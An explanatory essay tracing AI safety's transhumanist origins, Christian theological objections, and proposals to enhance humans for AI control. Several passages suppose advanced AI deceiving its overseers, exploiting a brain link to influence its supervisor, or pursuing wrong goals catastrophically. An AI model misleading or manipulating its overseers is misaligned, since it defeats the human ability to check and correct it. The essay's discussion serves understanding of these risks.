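# Religious Objections to Transhumanism and the Origins of AI Safety

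## How did concern about AI risk grow out of transhumanism?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and the present range of intelligence. Its adherents hope for drugs or genetic changes that raise intelligence, medicine that ends ageing, devices that link brains to computers, and uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. The AI safety movement is the loose body of researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its aim differs from transhumanism's, and its membership is now much more mixed. But two of the people who did most to start it, the self-taught American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, were transhumanists first. They tried out their early ideas on transhumanist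 mailing lists, and Bostrom published his in a transhumanist journal.

Many Christian theologians and some churches object to transhumanism, mostly over questions much older than computing, such as what gives a human life its worth and whether anyone can use technology to escape death. Whether those objections also apply to the movement to prevent AI catastrophe is first a historical question, because it depends partly on how much that movement took from its founders' transhumanist hopes.

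### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces the word "transhumanism" to a 1957 book by Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. Huxley wanted a name for the belief that the human species as a whole could transcend itself, which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Bostrom, who writes as an insider, describes the modern agenda as making enhancement safely available to all persons. He sees the movement as a continuation of Enlightenment humanism, with its trust in reason and individual liberty, and extends its concern to every sentient being.

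In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026), the International Theological Commission, a group of Catholic theologians who advise the Vatican, describes transhumanism as a philosophical movement whose members believe that human beings can and should use science and technology to overcome physical and biological limits, "in particular ageing and even death", and so shape their own evolution. Readers, including transhumanists, could accept this definition without accepting the criticisms that follow it. The commission says that the movement is centred on man, that it takes a "naively uncritical view" of progress, and that its search for immortality within this world is a presumption "both naive and arrogant". The charge of uncritical optimism fits Bostrom badly, since he also wrote a long catalogue of ways advanced technology could end the world.

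Posthumanism, in the commission's strict sense, is the view that no fixed human form deserves to survive as such, and that the boundary between humans and machines may dissolve. Transhumanists want to perfect the human being, while posthumanists doubt that there is any such thing to perfect and reject the idea that humans stand at the centre. The commission concedes that both definitions are still somewhat fluid. Uploading is a good example, because someone who hopes to live on as software wants to preserve a self but gives up the biological form that, in the commission's account, transhumanists want to perfect.

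When transhumanists write of "posthumanity", they usually mean, as Bostrom does, a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater capacities and far longer lives, which people alive today might one day join. This is the transhumanists' own goal, and using the word for it does not commit them to posthumanism in the Catholic sense.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

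For three decades no movement formed around Huxley's word. Enthusiasts for space colonies, life extension or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) met in separate small groups, and in Bostrom's account they shared no worldview. In 1988 Max More, a British immigrant to California, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine*. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and four years later they founded the Extropy Institute. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. His own version leaned libertarian at first and included "spontaneous order" among its principles, which he later replaced with "open society".

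The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list mattered more. He says that the list's quality varied but that, at its best, it was well ahead of anything in print on the implications of future technology. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who study global disasters, Ough (2025) counts Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler among the Extropians.

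In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views, and to be more academically respectable and free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association issued a Transhumanist Declaration, ran an annual conference called TransVision, and published the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

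Yudkowsky was interested more narrowly in the singularity, more specifically the prediction that self-improving AI will at some point transform the world within a very short time. Transhumanists disagreed about this prediction, and Bostrom reports that some expected no sudden change. Believers called themselves Singularitarians. They held that smarter-than-human intelligence was coming, could be good, and was worth deliberately working to bring about. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first message on Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 to 6 February 2000. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Members discussed transhumanism alongside superintelligent AI and existential risks. On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

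### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

The new Singularity Institute stated its mission on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". But the institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality (MIRI, 2024). On that assumption, moving fast made sense because the AI would know better than its makers what to do.

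The two accounts are consistent if Yudkowsky first proposed friendliness as a precaution. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) already treated whether a "transhuman mind" would benefit the world as a separate question, but he did not yet think the answer was likely to be no. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) remembers recommending friendly design "just to be sure", without knowing whether a superintelligence could pursue something worthless.

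The abstraction that convinced him came from writing a science fiction story. He had been comparing natural selection with human intelligence and, with only those two cases in view, had treated them as opposites. For the story he invented a third, a physical effect that was neither a mind nor evolution but constrained which outcomes could happen. He then saw that all three restrict the future to a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

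The change of vocabulary mattered because the word "goal" suggests someone who wants something and might, on reflection, come to want something better. An optimiser needs no such inner life, only a model that links possible actions to outcomes and a utility function that scores those outcomes. It then steers towards whatever scores highest. Changing the function would change what it steers towards. Improving the model would make it steer more effectively, but would not make the function any better for people. Yudkowsky now re-examined the AI design he had drawn up in 1997. He concluded, roughly, that it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything in its reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

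In a companion essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates this to late 2002 and describes the belief that had prevented it earlier. "Raised in technophilia", he had thought the future indestructible. He granted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but believed that if humanity survived that, the singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He later held that the only safe policy for someone as ignorant as he had been was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew that the ground was safe.

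Yudkowsky wrote these recollections six years later, and he admits that others had already corrected his memory of the period. The institute's change of direction is also hard to date. MIRI puts it around 2003, but *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) finds it unclear exactly when it happened. The reasoning does not depend on the biography, and it assumes nothing about ageing, death or the desirability of becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist but gave up the belief that progress turns out well on its own. According to a footnote to MIRI's update, he and his colleague Nate Soares want humanity to enhance human minds before it attempts the technical work of aligning AI.

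### The lost posthuman future as a catastrophe

Bostrom's main contribution in these years was a vocabulary. In May 2001 he told the extropians list that a draft of his paper *Existential Risks* was ready, and warned of spoilers for anyone planning to hear it at the Transvision conference in Berlin (Bostrom 2001). The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published it in March 2002, when Bostrom was at Yale. Oxford's catalogue record lists the article as peer-reviewed.

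In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted such outcomes into four kinds.

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster | A badly programmed superintelligence kills everyone |
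| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity can never become posthuman | A stable world government stops technological progress |
| Shriek | Some posthuman world arises, but a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One uploaded mind takes over and imposes its own preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses what people value | Evolutionary competition weeds out everything unproductive |

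Bostrom uses the word "posthuman" to define every kind of existential risk except the first. A crunch can happen without killing anyone. In one of his cases, "technological arrest", the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult. In another, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and permanently stops development. If a believer hoped that humanity would stay as it is forever, Bostrom's scheme would put that outcome in the same class as extinction.

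Bostrom also argued that delay could itself be a major existential risk if a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. Even a smooth transition eighty years away would then come too late for almost all of them, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the wide adoption of cryonics. He said that this condition contains a deep problem about value, which he left unresolved.

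Bostrom classes his main AI example as a bang. People tell a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Someone who doesn't want a posthuman future would still count that as a disaster, so it is unclear how far the worry about AI depends on transhumanist ideas. Bostrom also judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised people not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

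AI was only one of many dangers covered in Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks". In his rough ranking of sudden disasters that could cause human extinction, he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth in probability, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He even recommended developing superintelligence early, since it could help with the other dangers.

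The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", so the end of the human species would not by itself count as an existential risk if worthy successors carried on. Later writers more often use the term to mean either human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This leaves open what humanity's potential is, and a theologian and a transhumanist are likely to disagree about that.

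Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave the university more than £70 million, and a small part of it paid for the institute. According to Ough, the institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, including a European project on raising mental ability and a paper by Sandberg and Bostrom on what it would take to upload a brain. It also studied catastrophic risks. When machine learning began to advance quickly in the early 2010s, the researchers turned to AI and largely dropped enhancement. Bostrom was writing a book on catastrophic risks at the time, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and the subject reached readers beyond the Extropians.

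### Sources outside transhumanism

The fear predates all of these people. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler worried in print that machines would displace humanity as the dominant power on Earth. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, saw that people want machines to be both independent and subservient, and that the two wishes conflict. In 1960 he warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Yudkowsky met a very similar problem four decades later.

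In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention that people need ever make. Bostrom's history ends the quotation there, but Burden et al. include Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. The passage that singularitarians quoted hopefully therefore already contained the worry about control.

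Effective altruism, the movement to do good as cost-effectively as possible, had a different origin. Toby Ord, one of its founders and an early recruit to Bostrom's institute, was first influenced by Peter Singer's argument that we have as strong a duty to save people far away as to save a child drowning in front of us, and by research into which charities fight disease most cheaply. The movement later brought considerable money to work on the institute's ideas.

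Another strand of concern came from machine learning itself. Burden et al. divide the history into a speculative period up to about 2000, a largely theoretical one centred on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and a third that begins shortly after *Superintelligence*. In this third period, deep learning, the training of large neural networks, gave researchers real systems to study, and experiments multiplied. Researchers did not need a view about uploading to run them. But this strand is not entirely separate from the transhumanist one. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, had both spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute.

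Transhumanists inherited the problem, but they insisted that it was urgent, developed much of the theory, and founded the first organisations to work on it full-time. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and six related ideologies, make these transhumanist origins central to their criticism of the whole field. The field does have transhumanist origins, but it has others too.

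### The Christian ideas behind the objections

The religious critics rely on a few doctrines. The oldest, which Christians share with Jews, is the teaching in Genesis that God made human beings in his image. Theologians have long argued about whether the image consists in reason, rule over other creatures or the capacity for relationship. The doctrine matters to this dispute mainly because of what it implies about human worth. Human dignity, in the commission's words, "is not something we have constructed or acquired". If that is right, doubling a person's intelligence would not add to their dignity, and people with severe brain damage have as much dignity as anyone else.

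Resurrection of the body is the belief that God will raise the dead to embodied life. It differs from the survival of a soul without a body and from never dying. Christians take the risen Jesus as the pattern. He really died, and the life he received afterwards was transformed.

In Christian teaching, grace is God's free gift, which brings people to a fulfilment they cannot reach by effort. The commission connects it with "divine sonship", meaning that through Christ people become God's children and share in his risen life. The strongest word for this sharing is deification, or theosis, a central idea in Eastern Orthodox theology. Most Christians believe that a deified human being remains a creature and does not become God by nature, though Latter-day Saints understand the promise more literally.

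Like transhumanism, traditional Christianity hopes that human beings will be transformed. The commission titles its conclusion "The gift of divinisation as true humanisation". It lists four ways of responding to finitude: people can make an absolute of it, flee from it into a "fictitious infinity", try to come to terms with it, or live with the tension in the hope of a fulfilment that they receive as a gift. It recommends the last. It disagrees with transhumanism about where the transformation comes from and what it leaves intact. Some Christians, such as the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, have seen much less distance between the two hopes.

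*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* is one of the two main Catholic texts in this debate. The commission approved it unanimously in 2025. Its president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, then obtained Pope Leo XIV's approval and authorised publication on 9 February 2026, and it came out in March. The commission is an advisory body, and even with the pope's approval, its documents do not have the authority of papal teaching.

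Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour in the industrial age, and the Vatican released the new text ten days later. An encyclical is a formal letter by which a pope teaches the whole Church. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary, contrasts the letter with *Antiqua et Nova*, an earlier note on AI from Vatican departments, and credits the encyclical with the "full magisterial weight of social teaching". Catholics therefore owe more deference to Leo's letter than to the commission's document. But the letter has a wider subject, safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, whereas the commission focused on transhumanism and posthumanism.

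## Why would changing human beings make AI safer?

Some AI safety researchers recommend the kinds of changes to human beings that theologians object to, because they think these changes could help people control AI. To control an AI system, people have to understand it well enough to tell whether it is doing what they want. This gets harder as the system becomes more capable, and at some point people may be unable to check its plans or notice that it has misled them. They can respond by slowing the machines down or by becoming more capable themselves.

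Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) before turning to human intelligence, thinks the second response deserves far more money and talent than it gets. In a 2026 *FAQ*, he says people want an aligned AGI (an AI with general intelligence at or above the human level) only because they need more intelligence than they have and cannot raise their own enough. If they could, they would need AGI much less.

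Proposals to use uploading, brain implants or genetic selection as safety measures all rest on the premise that a human being would still want roughly what humans want after the change. Several safety researchers doubt this.

### Uploading

Engineers would have to reconstruct how a brain's cells connect after scanning it and before running the model. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. An emulation also has to produce those outputs through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

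The safety argument is that the motives of an emulated person would be easier to know than those of an AI. Developers have to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour and from partial views of its internals. An emulation of a particular person would start out with that person's motives, and colleagues might have known the person for thirty years. People who take the idea seriously have suggested copying trusted individuals to do safety research during a critical period, making an emulation gradually more intelligent until it becomes a superintelligence with human values, or studying an emulation as a working example of those values. None of these proposals requires the emulation to be the same person who was scanned, as long as it behaves as that person would.

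Even some opponents grant part of the argument. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts a successful emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned AGI". The post also describes the risks. An uploaded human could think faster than anyone else and alter their own mind, and would be cut off from the rest of humanity. People who behave well as colleagues have no track record in that position. Software can also be copied, so one flawed or ambitious person could become thousands. Bostrom used a takeover by one upload as his example of a shriek.

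The post's main objection, however, is to the research rather than the finished product. The usual worry is that scientists would learn enough about how brains compute for someone to build a brain-like AI, with no particular person's values, well before anyone could copy a person. How much this matters depends on how much neuroscience still contributes to AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo drafted with help from an AI model, includes a rough estimate that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

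The technology is a long way from any of these uses.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | All of it, nearly four decades ago | Basic movement, without learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All of an adult brain, in 2024 | Basic whole-brain models, promising in some circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Parts only | Regions, including the cortex |
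| Human | About 86 billion | Small samples, such as a cubic millimetre of cortex | 86 billion simplified neurons, far below real speed |

The human entry in the last column is easy to misread as an emulation of a human brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons at roughly 1/120th of real time, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. But the neurons were simplified, and nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so the model did not emulate any person's brain. The largest brain whose wiring scientists have completely mapped is still the fly's, which has about 600,000 times fewer neurons than ours. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, describes a more detailed model of the mouse cortex that reproduces the branches of individual cells and the signals crossing their membranes,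 though one of its makers called it "only the first step".

The main obstacles to scanning a human brain are scale and cost. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, and a microscope needs a resolution of about 15 nanometres to pick them out. By the memo's estimates, today's electron microscopes would need around 190,000 machine-years to scan one brain, at a cost of about $100 billion. Another method swells the tissue in a gel so that light microscopes can see the same detail, and with faster optics it might cost about $4 billion. Tracing the cells in the images costs extra. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the cost of mapping a neuron was about $16,000 in 1986 and is heading towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

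It may be harder to find out how the cells change. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken and regrow over hours and days, and without those rules an emulation could not learn or form memories. With slightly wrong rules, it might learn and feel differently from the original. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and changing one amino acid in one enzyme all measurably affect how people think or feel, so small errors in the model could matter a great deal. According to the memo, it is quite possible that an upload would turn out "effectively drunk or insane". In that case, even someone who had known the person for thirty years could not rely on that knowledge to judge the upload.

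The memo also gives reasons to expect AGI before human emulation. Even with a superintelligence to help, technicians or robots would have to slice, stain and image real tissue, and they would want to practise on mice. The author estimates that the first human emulation would come six months after AGI if everything goes right, and more realistically over a year after. Each emulation would then occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, cost about $40,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. These limits make an army of fast copies unlikely at first, but they also remove most of the benefit, because trusted copies could not keep up with AI. The author thinks emulations would be useful mainly if the world had stopped AI development in the meantime, and puts the chance that a moratorium holds and emulations are useful at about 1%. That number is a guess, but the reasoning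 behind it seems sound, because nobody in an open race would wait for the uploads.

### Merging with machines

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, send signals to it, or do both. Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink partly in response to AI. He has argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind because they can only convey information slowly, by speaking or typing. In his view, a brain link with much higher bandwidth would let them keep up.

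Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set out a similar idea in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge". *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026) treats the post as the background to his later company. Altman expected two intelligent species that wanted the same things to come into conflict, and he thought merging with AI was probably the best outcome for humans. He counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging, and he thought phones had already started the process.

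Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched publicly in January 2026 with a seed round of about $250 million, in which OpenAI was the largest investor. It hopes to use ultrasound to connect neurons to AI without invasive brain surgery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*, the company wants safer interfaces with higher bandwidth, and OpenAI sees these as a more natural way for people to interact with AI. The near-term goals are modest. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) describes hardware for controlling a computer by thought, and *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* (Bowden, 2026) describes Neuralink's aim similarly.

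Controlling a computer by thought is different from controlling a system more intelligent than oneself, which requires a person to judge what the system proposes and stop it if the proposal is bad. More bandwidth, meaning a faster flow of information between the two, would let the person learn of a plan and object to it sooner, but they would still have to judge it with the same brain. Suppose a weak chess player gets moves from a strong chess engine through an implant. The player will start winning. But if someone has tampered with the engine so that it makes a losing move on move forty, the player is no more likely to notice than if the moves had arrived on paper.

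A link that sends signals into the brain could even make oversight worse, because it would give the AI a direct way to influence its supervisor. Such a link looks safe only if people already have good reason to trust the AI, but merging with AI was supposed to help when they don't.

Greater bandwidth might still help when people have clear preferences that they cannot express quickly enough, because a better interface could let them correct an AI more often. An implant might also improve its owner's judgment by improving memory or reasoning, but the safety benefit would then come from the person's greater intelligence, not from the connection to an AI. Benson-Tilsen counts implants among the possible ways to make adults more intelligent, but he is not optimistic that they can be developed quickly. He writes in his *FAQ* that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could take years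 of research, and that a large gain in intelligence might require several such increases.

### Smarter people to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in biological enhancement. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes aligning a superintelligence as probably solvable in principle, but far beyond what today's researchers could get right "on the first critical try". A superintelligence with the wrong goals might not allow a second try. People "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might recognise their own blind spots and develop a theory of intelligence that works the first time.

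The site argues that such people would be more trustworthy than a machine of equal ability because humans come "pre-aligned". They share basic motivations, can usually follow one another's reasoning, and have at least some chance of telling who is kind. Even without solving alignment, smarter people might help by designing better treaties and institutions, or by speeding up medicine and science enough to weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI.

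The Berkeley Genomics Project takes a similar view in its funding appeal, Manifund's *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. It wants to delay AGI until humans can solve alignment, and to use the time to produce people who can solve it. "Germline" engineering means choosing or editing the genes of an embryo, or of the cells that make eggs and sperm. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to enhance adults if it were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such an effort, he expects adult enhancement to take decades. Researchers can learn which genetic variants are associated with higher intelligence from people who already carry them, whereas each experiment on an adult brain takes months or years to yield one data point. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them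 hard to reach.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who disagrees with this strategy. He writes that amplifying human intelligence has "a deeper and more intractable alignment problem" than AI does, unless one simply assumes that humans and their enhanced descendants have special access to human values. The one advantage he grants is that amplification will happen much later, probably towards the end of the century.

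This objection is stronger for larger changes. If parents choose one of ten embryos, the child is someone they could have had anyway, so there is no particular reason to expect inhuman values. Nobody has ever met a person far beyond the present human range, so there is less basis for trusting such a person's values. But the plan needs people like that, because smaller changes would do less for alignment.

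Very intelligent people might choose to work on building AI. Benson-Tilsen takes this possibility seriously and has begun a series on it, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), using "HIA" for human intelligence amplification. He expects amplification to lower the risk on balance, but asks for counterarguments and says he might talk himself out of working on it. Yudkowsky's early plans offer some support for the worry.

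### What choosing one embryo in ten would gain

Embryo selection is the only form of genetic enhancement that parents can already buy. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs, and a laboratory can test a few cells from each embryo. A polygenic score then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* compares companies such as Genomic Prediction and Herasight, which help parents rank embryos by expected health, among other things.

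Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out what the same procedure might do for intelligence. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is the product of two numbers:

expected gain = (how far the best of *n* embryos stands above the average, in standard deviations) × (the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos)

For ten embryos, the first number is about 1.54. For the second, Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of about 11.5 points. But getting 7.5 would require a predictor that captured genetic differences responsible for half of all the variation in IQ, and no existing predictor comes close to that. Half of the genetic variation is between families and doesn't help in choosing among siblings, which leaves a quarter of the total variation. The standard deviation of IQ is 15, and 15 × √0.25 is 7.5.

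In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical geneticist used sibling data to recalculate how much embryo selection could raise IQ. In a large sibling study, the best possible genetic score of the ordinary kind would explain about 14% of the variation in IQ, while the score available at the time explained 4.9%. Using the higher figure, a simulation of 100,000 families found a gain of about 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. A person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart typically differ by 8 points. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, had put the ceiling at 9 points because it relied on estimates from unrelated people.

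The formula shows how much depends on the predictor, and how little on making more embryos.

| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Best possible score at 14% | Earlier score at 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Ten healthy embryos is already an optimistic number for one couple.

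Newer scores predict better, but published figures can overstate how well they predict differences between siblings. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) reports that scores for cognitive and educational outcomes now explain up to 18% of the differences between people. Some of that predictive power comes from the family, because parents who carry the relevant variants also tend to provide different homes and schools. Siblings grow up in the same home, so this part doesn't help in choosing between them. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin et al., 2025) found that prediction weakens between siblings, as did several earlier studies of cognitive ability and education.

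The size of the drop is disputed. One commercial score kept about 88% of its predictive strength when its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings. Corrected for the shortness of the intelligence test, its correlation with ability within families was about 0.46, which implies a gain of a little over 7 points from selecting among ten embryos. The developers have not disclosed how they build the score, so outsiders cannot fully check that result. The score is also less accurate for people without European ancestry. A fair estimate for 2026 is therefore about 4 to 7 points, roughly half of what Shulman and Bostrom's assumption implies.

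Six IQ points would not make an ordinary child smarter than Einstein, but they could matter if very many parents took part. If a whole generation's average rose by 6 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people above 145 would go from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 215. Benson-Tilsen stresses the importance of having many highly intelligent people because nobody knows how to select for wisdom, sanity or philosophical insight, and he hopes some of them will have those qualities by chance.

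For larger gains, supporters rely on techniques that do not yet work in humans. If biologists could make eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, they could run several rounds of selection in the laboratory before any child was born, select whole chromosomes, or edit many genes in turn. Benson-Tilsen thinks the genetic knowledge is already good enough and that the remaining obstacles are in stem-cell biology. Parents who want healthy children would need almost the same technology, so companies have a reason to develop it whatever happens with AI.

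### Twenty years of growing up

An enhanced child would also have to grow up before they could be an active researcher. A commenter on *New cause area*, a forum post in favour of intelligence amplification, estimates that this would take 20 to 25 years.

AI is moving much faster than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If this continued, models would manage tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two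 years, when a child conceived today would be about a year old.

The trend may not continue, and it does not cover everything a researcher does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Models are also weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment as Yudkowsky describes it probably requires a lot of such judgement. But an embryo selected today would matter only if this weakness lasted about twenty years.

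Benson-Tilsen concedes most of this. He writes that genetic enhancement of children is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. But he doubts that anyone should be confident AGI will come that soon, because he thinks current models owe most of their ability to imitating human work, and he does not expect AI to speed up the most important kinds of research much. The second reason looks weaker since a November METR study, mentioned by Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

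His other argument is a calculation. Suppose there is a constant 5% chance each year that AGI arrives, that its arrival would be fatal, and that enhanced people would remove the danger in year 50. If earlier work brought that date forward to year 40, humanity's chance of survival would rise by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points, which is the probability that AGI would otherwise have arrived in those ten years. With a 10% chance each year, the gain is about 1 point. He considers even a 1-point gain well worth having.

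However, the result is very sensitive to the yearly chance. At 30%, the same ten years would be worth less than one in a million, because almost nobody would still be there to benefit. So the case for enhancement depends heavily on keeping the yearly chance low for several decades, which is why its supporters also want to halt AI. Even a six-year pause would be too short for a selected child to grow up. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for a halt in TIME, explaining that he had not signed an open letter for a six-month pause because he thought the proposal was "too little to solve it".

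Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement is just as necessary if AI development is halted. He expects people to get around any ban eventually, and asks how they should use the time before that happens. If a long-term solution exists, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. A sceptic could answer that governments able to enforce a ban for thirty years might be able to enforce it for longer, and would then need geniuses less. But they would have to maintain the ban indefinitely, while the computers and knowledge needed to break it probably become easier to get.

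## Would an uploaded mind be the person who was scanned?

A copied researcher would only have to behave like the original to do safety work, but a researcher who hoped to go on living as software would need the copy to be the same person. Many transhumanists hope to live on this way, and many religious critics think that hope rests on a mistake about what a person is.

Showing that an upload was conscious would not settle the dispute, because a conscious upload could still be a new person. Identical twins, for example, are both conscious but are two different people.

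### The person as a pattern

Patternism is the view that a person is a pattern of information that could survive in a different material. *The Desire to Upload* (Villegas, 2023), a theology dissertation at Boston University, credits the term to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The roboticist Hans Moravec held much the same view. *AI and the Afterlife* (Mladin, 2024), a report for the Christian think tank Theos, quotes his definition of a human being as "the pattern and the process" in the head and body. He called the rest "mere jelly".

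In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) argues that he cannot be the matter he consists of, because the body replaces its molecules within weeks, even inside neurons. He compares himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water changes every millisecond. He overstates the turnover, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but his argument only requires most of the material to change.

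He then raises a difficulty for his own view. Suppose technicians scan him in his sleep and build a copy that shares his pattern. In the morning they tell him that they no longer need his old body. Kurzweil says he "may beg to differ". The copy would remember being Ray, but the man in the bed might not know that it existed, and their experiences would differ from then on. He concludes that the copy is "not me". Destroying the original would not change that, so he would not survive being copied and then destroyed.

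Kurzweil, one of the best-known patternists, granted that a copy with the right pattern can be someone else. But this raised a problem for him, because his body is already replacing itself bit by bit. If replacement ends a person even when the pattern survives, then perhaps he is constantly giving way to someone who merely resembles him. He could not see how to reconcile his view of copies with the idea that a person survives an ordinary month, and he left the puzzle unsolved.

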